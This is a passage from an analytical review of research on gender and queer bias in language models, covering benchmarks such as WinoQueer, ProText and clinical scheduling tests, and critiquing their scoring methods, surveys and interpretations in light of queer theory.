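Hafner (2025) replies in *Do language models have an issue with gender?* that a woman with polycystic ovary syndrome, a trans woman or an intersex person may have raised testosterone without being a man. This is true, but a model can link testosterone strongly with men and still allow for exceptions. The paper's better arguments concern the link's possible effects. Tying womanhood to the ability to conceive can exclude trans women, and also cisgender women who can't or don't want to become pregnant. A model that infers organs from gender might misdiagnose a patient. Because millions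 of people use language models, repeating such links could make other combinations of sex and gender harder to imagine, much as Butler argues everyday language does.

The team worries that the illness results point to a risk of diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician blames a physical symptom on a patient's mental condition and treatment comes too late. They advise against using language models in healthcare where biased decisions could worsen existing inequalities. The study measures none of these harms directly. Misdiagnosis is the easiest to test for, because a researcher can give a model descriptions of two patients with the same medical needs and see whether it treats them differently.

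The population figures are also not enough to determine which ending is right for a particular sentence. Someone writing about women in general would usually write "women". Health services often choose a phrase such as "people who have a uterus" because some of those people aren't women. When writers use the phrase, the people they describe may therefore be trans or non-binary more often than the population figures suggest.

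### Choosing between two patients

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on decisions about patients. Each model acted as a scheduler with one open appointment and two candidates, one cisgender and one transgender. It was given their names, ages, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. The researchers used 100 pairs of invented patients and presented each pair in both orders, so that a tendency to choose the patient listed first wouldn't affect the result.

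When asked directly, all seven models answered that both candidates deserved equal treatment, but their choices were less even. Both OpenAI models and both Gemini models gave transgender candidates significantly more appointments for mental health and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models favoured cisgender candidates for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations.

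Hirsch and colleagues argue that the models confuse how common a need is in a group with how much a particular patient needs care. Most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, but a trans man with the same organs needs the same care. This argument is a good answer to the appeal to population frequencies in gynaecology, but it is less convincing for HIV tests. A clinic that knows nothing else about two patients might reasonably offer the test to the one from a group with a higher infection rate.

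The researchers then gave both patients symptoms that a doctor had rated as equally urgent. The preferences weakened but didn't disappear. This is stronger evidence of bias, since the prompts now included clinical information that gave no medical reason to favour either patient. Asking for an explanation often reduced the gap in gynaecology and prostate care, but not in mental health. In one case, Llama 3 70B passed over a transgender patient for a transvaginal ultrasound, and its explanation relied on the assumption that gender-affirming care had removed the need. Medical guidelines recommend offering trans people who still have the relevant organs the same cancer screening as cisgender women.

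These models are newer than most of those in the Oxford audit and were trained as chatbots, so chatbot training doesn't reliably remove such preferences. But the study didn't establish that the word associations cause the preferences, and real schedulers usually know more about their patients.

### Tests that state the right answer

*Inferred Author Gender as a Variable Affecting LLM Behaviour* notes that critics see the usual separation of "bias" from "legitimate" uses of gender as a weakness of the research. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) suggest making the separation clearer by distinguishing descriptive benchmarks, whose questions are about facts, from normative ones, whose questions are about what should happen according to stated values. Correlation benchmarks, such as completing "The woman worked as", don't specify whether the answer should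 match the world as it is or as it should be.

The prompt "The person who has testosterone is" belongs with the correlation benchmarks. Someone who wants an accurate description will expect "a man", while someone who wants the model to loosen the link between sex and gender will hope for more varied completions. They could accept every probability in the Oxford audit and still disagree about whether the results show a fault in the model.

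Test designers could make explicit whether a question is descriptive or normative. For a descriptive question, they might ask whether a patient listed as "male" in their medical record can have ovarian cancer. The answer is yes, because a trans man may have changed his record and kept his ovaries. For a normative question, they might state that a clinic addresses patients as they request, then ask how to begin a letter about a prostate examination to someone who goes by "Ms Jones".

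Wang and colleagues also object to treating every difference between groups as unfair, because some differences are real and relevant. The American military draft, for instance, applies to men and not to women. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed rewarded models for ignoring group differences. For each of eight topics, their own benchmark therefore has 1,000 questions where the groups should get different answers and 1,000 where they should get the same one. A model that always treats groups differently, or always treats them the same, can't do well on both sets.

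The same design would suit sex and gender. Evaluators could ask a model which of two patients needs cervical screening, a trans man with a cervix or a trans woman without one. They could also ask it to compare the trans man's need with that of a cisgender woman of the same age who has a cervix. A model that relied on gender identity alone would get both questions wrong, and one that treated all patients alike would get the first wrong. Butler and Byrne would disagree about whether the trans man is a man, but the correct answers to both questions depend only on who has a cervix.

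## Benchmarks built with queer communities

Researchers or paid crowd workers usually choose the stereotypes in a bias test. Felkner, Jang and colleagues instead began their benchmark *WinoQueer* (2023) by surveying 295 LGBTQ+ adults about the stereotypes that hurt them. Two other teams have since adapted it to German and Dutch. The surveys determine which stereotypes these benchmarks cover but not how the scoring works, and the main objection from queer theory is to the scoring.

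### From survey answers to sentence pairs

Felkner and colleagues surveyed English speakers recruited through university mailing lists, online LGBTQ+ groups and social media. One question was "What stereotypes or biases about your gender identity have harmed you?" Harm could mean anything from emotional discomfort to violence or a lost job. They read all the answers and turned the common ones into 182 short phrases, such as "are sinful".

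A program combined these phrases with 11 templates, 60 first names, three sets of pronouns and nine identity labels. Each pair contains a sentence with an identity label and a copy that replaces the label with a word for a majority group. "Gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "pansexual" and "asexual" become "straight" in one pair and "heterosexual" in another, while "transgender" and "nonbinary" become "cis" and "cisgender". "Queer" and "LGBTQ" can refer to sexuality or gender, so they are paired with all four words. This produced 45,540 pairs, many of which repeat the same stereotype with a different name.

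### Scoring one pair

One pair consists of "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". With a model such as BERT, which fills in blanks, the tester hides each shared word in turn and records the probability that the model gives it:

score = 100 × Σ log P(shared word | all the other words)

With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Hidden word | "LGBTQ people are sinful" | "Heterosexual people are sinful" |
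|---|---|---|
| people | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| are | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| sinful | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.0008 | 0.00032 |
| Score | −713 | −805 |

The first sentence has the higher score, so the pair counts as stereotypical. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs that count as stereotypical, and Felkner and colleagues treat 50 as perfect. For models that write from left to right, the calculation uses only the words before each shared word.

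The tester never hides the identity label, so the label's rarity doesn't directly lower the score. But the label still affects the probability of the words around it. If "sinful" had a probability of 0.002 in both sentences, the sentence about LGBTQ people would still score higher, because in this example "people" is more probable after "LGBTQ" than after "heterosexual", a difference unrelated to sin. The percentage also ignores the size of each difference, so a pair in which the stereotype is 1% more probable counts as much as one in which it is a hundred times more probable.

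### Scores for models from 2018 to 2022

Felkner and colleagues tested 20 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The largest had 7.1 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Every model scored above 50, with a mean of 66.5 and a range from 55.8 to 79.8. A medium-sized GPT-2 had the lowest score, but its results varied widely between groups. The stereotypical sentence scored higher in 97% of the pairs about asexual people but only 27% of those about trans people.

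The researchers then trained 16 of the models further on about four million tweets on LGBTQ+ topics, and the mean score fell from 66.5 to 49.5. A similar amount of news text lowered it only to 57.2. The mean after training on tweets was close to the ideal of 50 because high and low scores offset each other. Half of the 16 models scored below 50, one of them at 36.7, while another still scored 70.3. A score below 50 means that the model links these stereotypes more readily with straight and cisgender people, and Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out what that means in practice.

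### German and Dutch versions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) translated all the pairs with Google Translate and then changed 64% of the results. The software had often translated "queer" as the German for "strange" and "straight" as the word for a straight line. They also surveyed 103 queer people, who reported 430 experiences of bias in German-speaking settings. Common themes were that being queer is a phase (27 reports) or a fashion spread by the media (20). The researchers wrote 387 new pairs from these reports.

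Beuk and Spanakis (2026) ran a smaller survey for the Dutch benchmark *WinoQueer-NL*, asking 43 queer Dutch speakers whether they recognised stereotypes from a set of 171 translated ones. Only six to nine people judged each stereotype, and the threshold for keeping it was low, at 30% recognition among those with an opinion. The benchmark kept 145 of the stereotypes, and respondents supplied 22 more, such as that queer people have blue hair or are unfit to be parents. The final set has 42,906 pairs.

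The table gives the average bias score for several identities in each version.

| | English, 20 models | German, translated pairs, 8 models | German, new pairs, 8 models | Dutch, 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 65.4 | 64.6 | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Non-binary | 70.8 | 68.7 | 35.7 | 79.0 |
| Asexual | 75.9 | 47.6 | 63.5 | 50.7 |
| Lesbian | 69.0 | 42.9 | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| Gay | 64.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 37.0 |
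| Queer | 60.0 | 51.0 | 66.6 | 40.4 |
| All pairs | 66.5 | 49.3 | 56.3 | 50.5 |

The three teams tested different models, so the bottom row doesn't show that German and Dutch models are fairer than English ones. The Dutch average of 50.5 is also misleading because it hides large differences between identities. One small Llama model scored 96.4 for non-binary people and 5.9 for gay people. The average also depends heavily on "queer" and "LGBTQ", which are paired with extra terms and so make up nearly half of the Dutch pairs. Both score below 50. When Beuk and Spanakis gave all nine identities equal weight, the average rose to 55.6.

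The new German pairs produced a higher average score than the translated ones. The difference was largest for a version of BERT trained only on German, which scored 56.4 on the translated pairs and 83.0 on the new ones. Morch and Braun suggest that it had absorbed local stereotypes that a translated American list misses. This is plausible, but three of the eight models scored lower on the new pairs. Morch and Braun also conclude that bias against trans and non-binary people is consistently the strongest, but non-binary people have the lowest average score of any group on the new pairs.

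To capture the size of each preference, Morch and Braun add a "soft score":

soft score = 100 × s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

Here s₁ is the score of the stereotypical sentence and s₂ that of its partner. The pair about sin would get a soft score of 100 × 805 / (713 + 805), or 53.0. That looks almost balanced, although the product for the stereotypical sentence was 2.5 times as large. The formula divides logarithms, which makes the difference look small, especially in longer sentences. If extra shared words lowered both scores by 2,000, the soft score would fall to 50.8, although the preference would still be 2.5-fold. A soft score near 50 is therefore poor evidence that a preference is weak. Subtracting one score from the other would avoid the problem.

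Dutch respondents also rated how offensive the stereotypes were. These ratings barely correlated with the strength of the models' preferences (0.12 at most). Respondents did not find the stereotype "are creative" at all offensive, but it counts towards the bias score in the same way as a claim that LGBTQ people are contagious.

### Pronouns in longer texts

*ProText*, which researchers at Apple released in 2026, tests how models handle a person's gender when rewriting a text. A hundred paid writers from Ireland, India and the United States produced 640 texts averaging 66 words. Each is about someone identified by a name, job, title or family relationship, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. A model rewrites the text as journalism or makes it funnier. The researchers then check whether the model changed the person's gender or added one that the original didn't give.

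They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025. When the original text used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually in line with stereotypes. For people with no stereotypical gender, they added "he" more often than "she". In one text, Mrs Thompson, who goes by "they", was called "she" everywhere except inside a quotation, which kept "they".

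Errors were least common for people identified by their jobs, which is how most existing benchmarks identify people. The Apple team suspects that developers have reduced bias about jobs but not about titles and family relationships.

Some errors involved couples. In a text where Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o changed the phrase to "her husband". Gemini used "an honest man" for a writer who was looking forward to calling Kelsey "my wife". Eli could be a woman and the writer could be a man, so the models may have guessed correctly, but they inferred one person's gender from the other's, as one would expect from Butler's heterosexual matrix. Cases like these and several other kinds of mishandled gender made up 2.2% of the data.

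The Apple team consulted eight LGBTQ+ people who often use neopronouns, such as "ze" or "fae", though it didn't start from a community survey. The eight confirmed that a tester could simply replace "they" with neopronouns in the texts. The released texts don't include neopronouns, partly because the models already performed poorly with "they".

### Queer slang

In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) tested whether models can explain queer slang. They compiled 118 terms from research papers and online glossaries, then searched 185,795 entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Of 3,184 matching sentences, they discarded 1,833 in which the word had an unrelated meaning and 327 with harmful or vulgar content. The remaining 1,024 sentences cover 77 of the terms. Denitto sorted the sentences and discussed some difficult cases with Savoldi,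 so this benchmark had no community panel either.

Four models wrote definitions, and the researchers checked 200 by hand, all from two of the models. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined it correctly 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64%. When the prompt also included an example sentence and called the term queer slang, they were correct 100% and 90% of the time.

Some of the early mistakes were reasonable, because models without context tended to take "bear" in its everyday sense, as most people would. Because the better prompt already identified the term as queer slang, the 100% doesn't show how well Claude would recognise such slang in an ordinary conversation. Of the 1,024 sentences, 612 contain terms that other groups also use, such as "slay", which is common in African American English, so a model could know these terms without knowing much about queer communities.

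### Whether "straight" is the right comparison

Pairing sentences assumes that every queer identity has a heterosexual or cisgender opposite, which queer theorists have reasons to doubt. Warner used "queer" to mean opposition to the normal in general, so no particular kind of person is its opposite. Asexual people feel little or no sexual attraction, so "heterosexual" is no more their opposite than "gay" is. A trans woman who is attracted to men may be both trans and straight, which puts her on both sides of the comparison. The pairs also make the majority the baseline, since a model gets a perfect score by treating queer people the way it treats straight and cisgender people.

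The baseline also causes a practical problem. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined several bias benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs, the source of WinoQueer's scoring method. Some of the faults in CrowS-Pairs are simple mistakes, such as the pair in which "lesbians" becomes "white". But they also found that phrases such as "straight man" are unnatural, because writers seldom mention a man's sexuality unless he isn't straight. A model may give a sentence about a straight man a low probability for that reason alone. CrowS-Pairs's creators have since accepted that it isn't a good indicator of social bias.

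Felkner and colleagues checked their sentences by hand to avoid the first kind of error, but they still paired queer terms with "straight" and "cis". Morch and Braun concede that these words probably appear mostly in writing that is already sensitive to queer people. Beuk and Spanakis add that scoring only the shared words can't remove the effect completely, as the scores for "people" showed in the worked example. Heteronormativity leaves few natural sentences in the training text for comparison, which makes its own effects harder to measure.

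Defenders of paired sentences can reply that any comparison needs a reference group. If "sinful" has a probability of 0.002 after "gay people are", nobody can tell whether that is high without the figure for another group. Using straight people as the reference doesn't make them the ideal, just as comparing women's pay with men's doesn't imply that women should live like men. Naming groups also helps reveal harm, since the Dutch team could see how badly some models treated non-binary people only because it had a label for them.

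This reply makes a convincing case for having a reference group, but the reference doesn't have to be the word "straight". A tester could compare "Tom and his husband" with "Tom and his wife", which are both natural phrases. *ProText* doesn't need a majority group because it uses each text's original as the reference. If a bias shows up with several references, the objection to that finding is much weaker. WinoQueer already has pairs with "straight" and pairs with "heterosexual", so comparing the two sets would be an easy place to start.

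### What the surveys add and whom they miss

Community surveys improve one part of a benchmark's validity, its coverage of the stereotypes that people actually face. A direct Dutch translation would have included 26 stereotypes that few respondents recognised and missed 22 that they had encountered. Beuk and Spanakis still had to leave out some biases that respondents described, because these didn't fit any of the 11 templates. A survey also can't show that a high score predicts harm to the model's users, and Beuk and Spanakis cite earlier work in which such scores didn't reliably predict bias in practical tasks.

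Respondents to the WinoQueer survey were mostly American, and younger adults were overrepresented. Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented compared with the US population, and nobody under 18 could take part. To protect respondents' privacy, the Dutch team asked only about their identities, so it can't check who is missing. All three surveys were for people who call themselves queer or LGBTQ+. A man who has sex with men but rejects those labels would probably not have answered, even if the same stereotypes hurt him.

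### The *Bound by the Bounty* workshops

Survey respondents could report stereotypes but had little say in how the test worked. In *Bound by the Bounty*, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) asked people about the process used in bias bounties, in which a company invites the public to look for biased results in its systems and judges the entries by its own rules. Twitter held one in 2021.

The researchers ran two three-hour workshops at the 2022 FAccT conference, one online and one in person. Nine teams of about three to five people either revised an existing list of harms or drew up a new one. The researchers then sorted the teams' notes into themes, and repeated this until they agreed.

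Seven teams objected that data categories misrepresent people, and four wanted to be able to change their recorded identity over time. Six discussed the risks of taking part, such as being outed by reporting a harm. One team judged labels by how they are used. It noted that queer people can find it "empowering and affirming" to link their identity to a familiar category, but warned that asking shoppers for their gender could reinforce the idea that clothes have a gender.

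Dennler and colleagues conclude that bias bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives directly, so this conclusion depends heavily on the researchers' own argument about power. They also point out that everyone present spoke English, had some technical knowledge and could attend an academic conference.

### Queer in AI

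Queer in AI, which organised the workshops, tries to govern itself without a fixed idea of who its members are. According to Ovalle and colleagues, it had a president and officers for its first two years, then dropped these roles because no small group could represent such different people. By 2023 it had about 870 members. The 252 respondents to its 2021–22 survey could write in their own identities. Volunteers still had to sort these answers into categories to publish totals, and some answers didn't fit any combination of categories.

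Some of Queer in AI's work needs no identity labels. Researchers often cite trans colleagues under names those colleagues no longer use. The organisation wrote a program that compares the references in a paper with current publication databases and flags author lists that don't match. It can catch an old name without anyone recording who is trans.

The organisation has its own limitations. It works only in English, often meets at times that suit Europe and America, and got about 80% of its 2022 income from corporate sponsors.

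### Refusing to be classified

Some people would rather not be classified, even with better categories. A person might leave the gender question on a form blank, or a community might demand that a company abandon a system. One workshop team asked whether employers should use algorithms in hiring at all. Dennler and colleagues think affected communities should be able to stop a project before anyone builds it, which a contest to find faults in a finished product doesn't allow.

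Refusing to disclose can also hide discrimination. Suppose an employer interviews eight of its 40 trans applicants, or 20%, and 30% of its other applicants. Twenty of the trans applicants disclosed that they are trans, and six of them got interviews. The other 20 left the question blank, perhaps because they had learned to be careful in earlier jobs, and only two of them got interviews. An auditor who uses the recorded labels will calculate an interview rate of 30% for trans applicants and find no gap.

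Many queer scientists have asked for more classification. Ovalle and colleagues complain that the US National Science Foundation delayed collecting data on sexual orientation and gender identity for years, despite requests from queer scientists. Without such data, it is hard to show how queer people fare in science. Queer in AI has used its survey results to argue that universities should drop application fees and a standard entrance exam.

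One workshop team proposed that local youth centres hold sensitive data, while technology companies would provide tools but have no control. An employer's auditor could then ask a trusted organisation for selection rates without learning who is trans. Some people who would leave an employer's form blank would probably answer under this arrangement, though in a small company even a selection rate could reveal that someone is trans.

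## Experiments on text that language models generate

Most people use language models in conversation, where the model writes whole messages. A template test can't show how readers interpret such messages, or whether a bias in one sentence persists when another sentence comes before it. Several recent experiments address these questions, and some of the researchers drew on Butler or other queer theorists.

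### Chats with a masculine or feminine model

Faezeh Fadaei, Jenny Carla Moran and Taha Yasseri ran the experiment in *A Cracked Mirror* in October 2026. They registered their plan before collecting the data. They recruited about 1,080 American adults and kept 1,060 in the analysis, each of whom had five three-minute chats with a language model. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and each used either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5 for all five chats.

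Before every chat, a program picked a topic at random (commuting, relationships, sports or none) and a number from 0 to 6, which it put into the model's hidden instructions. Zero meant "very masculine-coded language" and 6 meant "very feminine-coded language". The instructions gave no examples, so the models had to supply their own idea of masculine and feminine writing. Participants couldn't ask about gender. After each chat they rated their partner on the same seven steps and explained their choice. The 5,264 usable chats produced these ratings:

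| Instruction to the model | Number | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 | 2 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 | 2 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 | 3 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 | 3 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 | 4 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 | 5 |

The average rose at every step, so the models were producing cues that readers recognised. Models given feminine instructions wrote longer messages that included "aww" and "sweetie", while those given masculine instructions wrote short, direct ones. Some participants found the feminine style infantilising and the masculine style rude.

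### Why the ratings bunched in the middle

The instructions covered six points of the scale, but the average ratings covered only 2.5. This is partly because nobody can rate a "very masculine" partner below 0, so any disagreement among participants pulls the average towards the middle.

The medians suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. At the feminine end, the median rating was "moderately feminine", and a minority of much lower ratings pulled the average down to 4.27. At the masculine end, the median was only "slightly masculine", so at least half the ratings were no stronger than that. The researchers add that people may understand "slightly" and "very" differently, and that some were reluctant to endorse a stereotype. One participant, for example, took football as a masculine cue, then remarked that she had watched a game the day before.

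The average of 2.73 for the neutral instruction is just below the midpoint of 3, so it leans slightly masculine. The average would be the same if 73 of 100 people had chosen the midpoint and 27 had gone one step towards masculine. The lean is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error is only about 0.05. The largest jump in the table is between the neutral instruction and "slightly feminine", which may mean that readers noticed femininity sooner than masculinity.

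The researchers interpret this in light of the feminist argument, which they trace to Beauvoir, that people treat the masculine as the unmarked norm. A simpler possible explanation is the hidden instructions, which capped every message at 200 characters and banned emojis. Since participants associated short, plain messages with masculinity, these rules may have made every partner seem a little more masculine. The researchers also warn that a model told to be neutral isn't the same as a model with no instruction about gender, so the 2.73 doesn't show how people perceive an ordinary chatbot.

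### Topics, models and participants

Topic affected ratings mostly when the instructions were masculine, and the differences shrank towards the feminine end. Under masculine instructions, participants rated chats about sports as the most masculine and chats about relationships as the least, with commuting in between. One participant thought that a "very feminine" partner sounded "like my husband or brother" because of its knowledge of mixed martial arts, and rated it slightly masculine.

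GPT-5.5 seemed the least masculine of the three models under masculine instructions, and Mistral seemed the most feminine under feminine ones. One participant called a "very masculine" Mistral partner a "gym bro". Mistral chats averaged 6.9 exchanges, compared with about five for the other two models, so participants had more text to judge. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models seemed different because of their style or because of the amount of text.

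Women and men gave similar ratings at both ends of the scale, but in the middle, women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did. The p-value for the neutral instruction was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, which would be weak evidence on its own. However, the difference was in the same direction at all three middle steps for each of the three models.

Only 19 participants described themselves as non-binary, genderfluid or agender. With five chats each, they supplied about 14 ratings per instruction, and the researchers considered it irresponsible to compare them with more than a thousand women and men. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how people outside those two groups perceive these models.

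The scale runs along one line from masculine to feminine, a limitation that a larger sample wouldn't fix. A partner who mixed boxing with endearments and one who gave no gendered cues could both get a 3, although the label "neither masculine nor feminine" fits only the second. One non-binary participant noticed the limitation and qualified a rating with "if we're talking specifically Man/Woman". The psychologist Sandra Bem avoided this problem in 1974 with a questionnaire that scored masculinity and femininity separately.

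### How models write queer characters

In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) studied what language models write when the prompt mentions that someone is queer. They had models role-play conversations between friends, doctors and patients, landlords and tenants, or supervisors and employees, and write and discuss letters of recommendation. The model either played the person with the stated identity or spoke to that person. The researchers compared the texts for queer, "marked" non-queer (such as "a cis man") and unmarked (such as "a man") identities. An updated version from October 2026 covers four models and uses three methods.

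One method used a simple classifier trained to predict the group from the words in a text, regardless of their order. The table gives the percentage of texts in each group that the classifier labeled correctly, as a range over the five settings.

| | Queer | Marked non-queer | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84–94 | 67–83 | 62–76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85–94 | 79–92 | 67–83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79–87 | 38–57 | 30–42 |
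| Qwen3.5 35B | 73–94 | 41–82 | 18–84 |

Queer texts were easier to recognise in 38 of the 40 comparisons. In Gemma's housing conversations, the words "ceiling", "leak" and "mold" distinguished the unmarked tenants, which suggests that these tenants complained about the flat. The words for queer tenants included "regardless" and "appreciated". In letters of recommendation, both Gemma and Llama associated queer students with "resilience".

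These percentages probably overstate how differently the models treat queer people. The lists include words such as "binary" and "queer", so the classifier could sometimes succeed because the model had repeated the identity in its instructions. The classifier might also confuse the two non-queer groups with each other, which would lower both groups' scores. For gpt-oss, the lists for the non-queer groups include programming terms such as "regex" and "kwargs", which suggests that some of its texts weren't proper role-plays.

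A second method used human readers. Three LGBTQ+ people read each text and judged whether the person was queer. Ghosal and colleagues assumed that a share p of the texts contained no clue, so that readers guessed as if tossing a coin. For the remaining texts, each reader answered "queer" with probability θ. The probability that all three readers say "queer" is then

p × 0.5³ + (1 − p) × θ³

In the best fit for texts about queer people, an estimated 26% of Llama's texts (p = 0.26) and 62% of Gemma's (p = 0.62) gave readers no clue. When a clue was present, readers almost never missed it (θ = 1.00 for Llama and 0.99 for Gemma). All three readers should therefore recognise about 77% of Llama's queer characters but only 45% of Gemma's. By this measure, Gemma looks considerably less stereotyped than by the classifier's 84–94%.

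Readers could also answer "undecided", which the main analysis counts as "queer". Counting it as "not queer" instead hardly changes the estimates for queer characters. For Llama's non-queer characters, however, the share of answers that count as "queer" falls from 29% to about 3%, so roughly a quarter of the answers must have been "undecided".

The third method compared topics using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups of texts cover the same topics in the same proportions and, measured in bits, 1 when they share no topics. If one group were entirely about family and the other split evenly between family and coming out, the divergence would be 0.31. The differences between queer texts and both other groups were statistically significant for every model and setting. In conversations with a doctor, a smaller Gemma model often brought up pronouns, transition and hormones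 for queer patients, and symptoms and appointments for others. The researchers compare this with "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a doctor asks a trans patient about transition when the problem is a broken arm.

The divergence shows that queer characters' topics differ from other characters' topics, but it doesn't show that they cover fewer. Llama's queer characters talked about family, holidays and work, as the other characters did, and also about identity and acceptance. The paper's main claim is that queer characters' stories are narrower. Showing this would require counting the topics each group covers and measuring how evenly its stories are spread across them.

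Some difference is also realistic, since queer people have more occasion to talk about coming out. Ghosal and colleagues accept this but reply that queer people have plenty of routine conversations too, and that a constant focus on identity restricts how others imagine their lives. This worry is reasonable, but the study has no human-written conversations for comparison, so it can't show how much the models exaggerate. The instructions may also contribute, since a writer who is told that a tenant is gay will probably assume that it matters to the story. The marked non-queer texts partly control for this, though people rarely mention that a tenant is cisgender.

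### One extra sentence

Sagar Kumar and colleagues tested how stable a model's gender stereotypes are when the surrounding text changes. For *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, they had five small open models fill the blank with "he" or "she" in sentences such as

The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash.

Some runs began with an extra sentence, "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." The word "she" refers to the technician and the blank refers to the customer, so the extra sentence seems to give no information about the customer's gender. Other runs used "he" instead, or began with an unrelated sentence such as "The sky is blue."

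Without an extra sentence, four of the five models tended to choose "she" more often for roles that people rate as feminine. When a sentence with "he" or "she" came first, that correlation disappeared in almost every case. It remained only in Llama after "he", where it was weaker. In most models, the pronoun in the extra sentence now predicted the answer best, and the models tended to repeat it.

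This is a serious problem for benchmarks made of isolated sentences, because the stereotype they measure may disappear in a longer text. But the models may have misunderstood the sentences. When the researchers asked whom the blank referred to and offered two choices, the models were right between 45% and 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model that thinks the blank refers to the technician is right to repeat "she". Kumar and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people, who might be influenced by the first pronoun too, for example by preferring "he" for the customer to keep the two characters apart.

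The researchers go further and report that 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, show a dependence on context that can't be reduced to repeating a pronoun. They use a test that physicists and psychologists developed for measurements whose order matters. Score "she" as +1 and "he" as −1, and average over many runs. Let a and b be the averages for the two characters when one sentence comes first, and c and d the averages for the same characters when the order is reversed. The printed formula then amounts to

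ΔC = |ab − cd| − (|a − c| + |b − d|)

A pair counts as irreducibly dependent on context if ΔC is above zero, but this formula can never give a positive value. All four averages lie between −1 and 1, so replacing a with c changes the product by at most |a − c|, and replacing b with d changes it by at most |b − d|. With averages of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, for instance, ΔC is 0.56 − 1.6, or −1.04. The researchers presumably calculated something else, perhaps using how often the two pronouns matched, which could be positive. Until it is clear what they calculated, the percentages deserve less weight than the simpler finding about stereotypes.

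### Normativity as a pull towards the usual output

A 2026 proposal takes from queer theory the idea that something is queer only in relation to a norm, and turns it into a measurement. The user first chooses features that matter, such as whether a character is male or whether a couple is of the same sex, and scores each story from 0 to 1 on every feature. The model's average scores for a given prompt are its norm. A story's deviance is its distance from that norm:

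deviance = √(average over the features of (story's score − model's average)²)

A model becomes more normative when a few features crowd out the rest and its stories cluster around the average.

The measure has had one small trial, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, which wrote roughly 200 short love stories about a nurse. Other language models scored the stories for four features, and the average scores were 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse, 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0 for a same-sex couple. Based on these averages, a story about a female nurse and her husband has a deviance of 0.14, and one about a male nurse and his husband has a deviance of 0.93. About one in eight American nurses is a man, so the model seems to have exaggerated a real pattern.

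When the model was given a story that began "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the score for a same-sex couple rose to 0.20. With "her partner" instead, it was below 0.01. The word "partner" appears in both, so it can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is Butler's heterosexual matrix, in which people expect a man who departs from one part of the norm, by doing a job they consider feminine, to depart from the rest. But a model could learn the same association from stereotypes about male nurses in its training text, whether or not Butler is right about what gender is.

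The proposal also describes ways to push a model away from its usual output, by retraining it or by favouring unusual stories. Nobody has reported a test of these methods. It also isn't obvious that they would help queer people, because a rare output isn't necessarily valuable. To address this, the proposal lets communities choose the features and rule out harmful ones, but then those choices, rather than the distance formula, determine what counts as an improvement.

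This measure uses an average, which shows only what is common, but in the theory behind it, Butler and Warner treat a norm as something that people enforce. For example, most people are right-handed, but in most places nobody now punishes people for being left-handed.

### Whether these experiments test Butler's theory

*Unequal Voices* mainly records stereotypes. Its models write a reply to an opening line and nobody responds, so the texts show which associations the models have learned but not how those associations affect anyone. The pronoun experiment shows that a model's choice depends on the surrounding text. Kumar and colleagues describe the bias as "constructed anew in each discourse setting", which sounds like Butler. But a stereotype that one sentence can erase is, if anything, a poor example of Butler's theory, in which gender seems solid because people repeat the same norms from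 one setting to the next.

*A Cracked Mirror* comes closer, because the ratings depended on both the model's words and the participant's expectations. At the end, about 90% of participants still thought their partner was an AI, yet they rated its gender. This fits Butler's claim that people can read a gender from acts with no inner gender behind them. But the form required a rating, so the ratings don't show that participants would have thought about gender without being asked. Critics of Butler can accept the result too, since readers can recognise a man's voice in a novel by a woman without concluding that real men have no inner gender.

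In Butler's terms, a model that follows an instruction to sound feminine is giving a performance, like a drag act, which is not the same as performativity. The participants' explanations reveal some of the norms behind the performance, but three-minute chats are too short to show those norms changing. The pronoun paper mentions another 2026 study by Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, of language models in a simulated social network. Individual models' gender was fluid, but models of similar gender came to associate with each other. Unlike the short chats, that design follows repetition over time, although no people took part.

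The chat experiment may already contain data for a better test, similar to the infant studies that Nussbaum cites. Fadaei and her co-authors have the participants' half of every conversation, and could check whether people wrote more warmly, or gave more orders, to a model given feminine instructions. To separate the effect of the label from that of the writing style, they would need another experiment that keeps the model's style the same and changes only the gender participants are told it has.

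## Whether disputed gender labels can still measure discrimination

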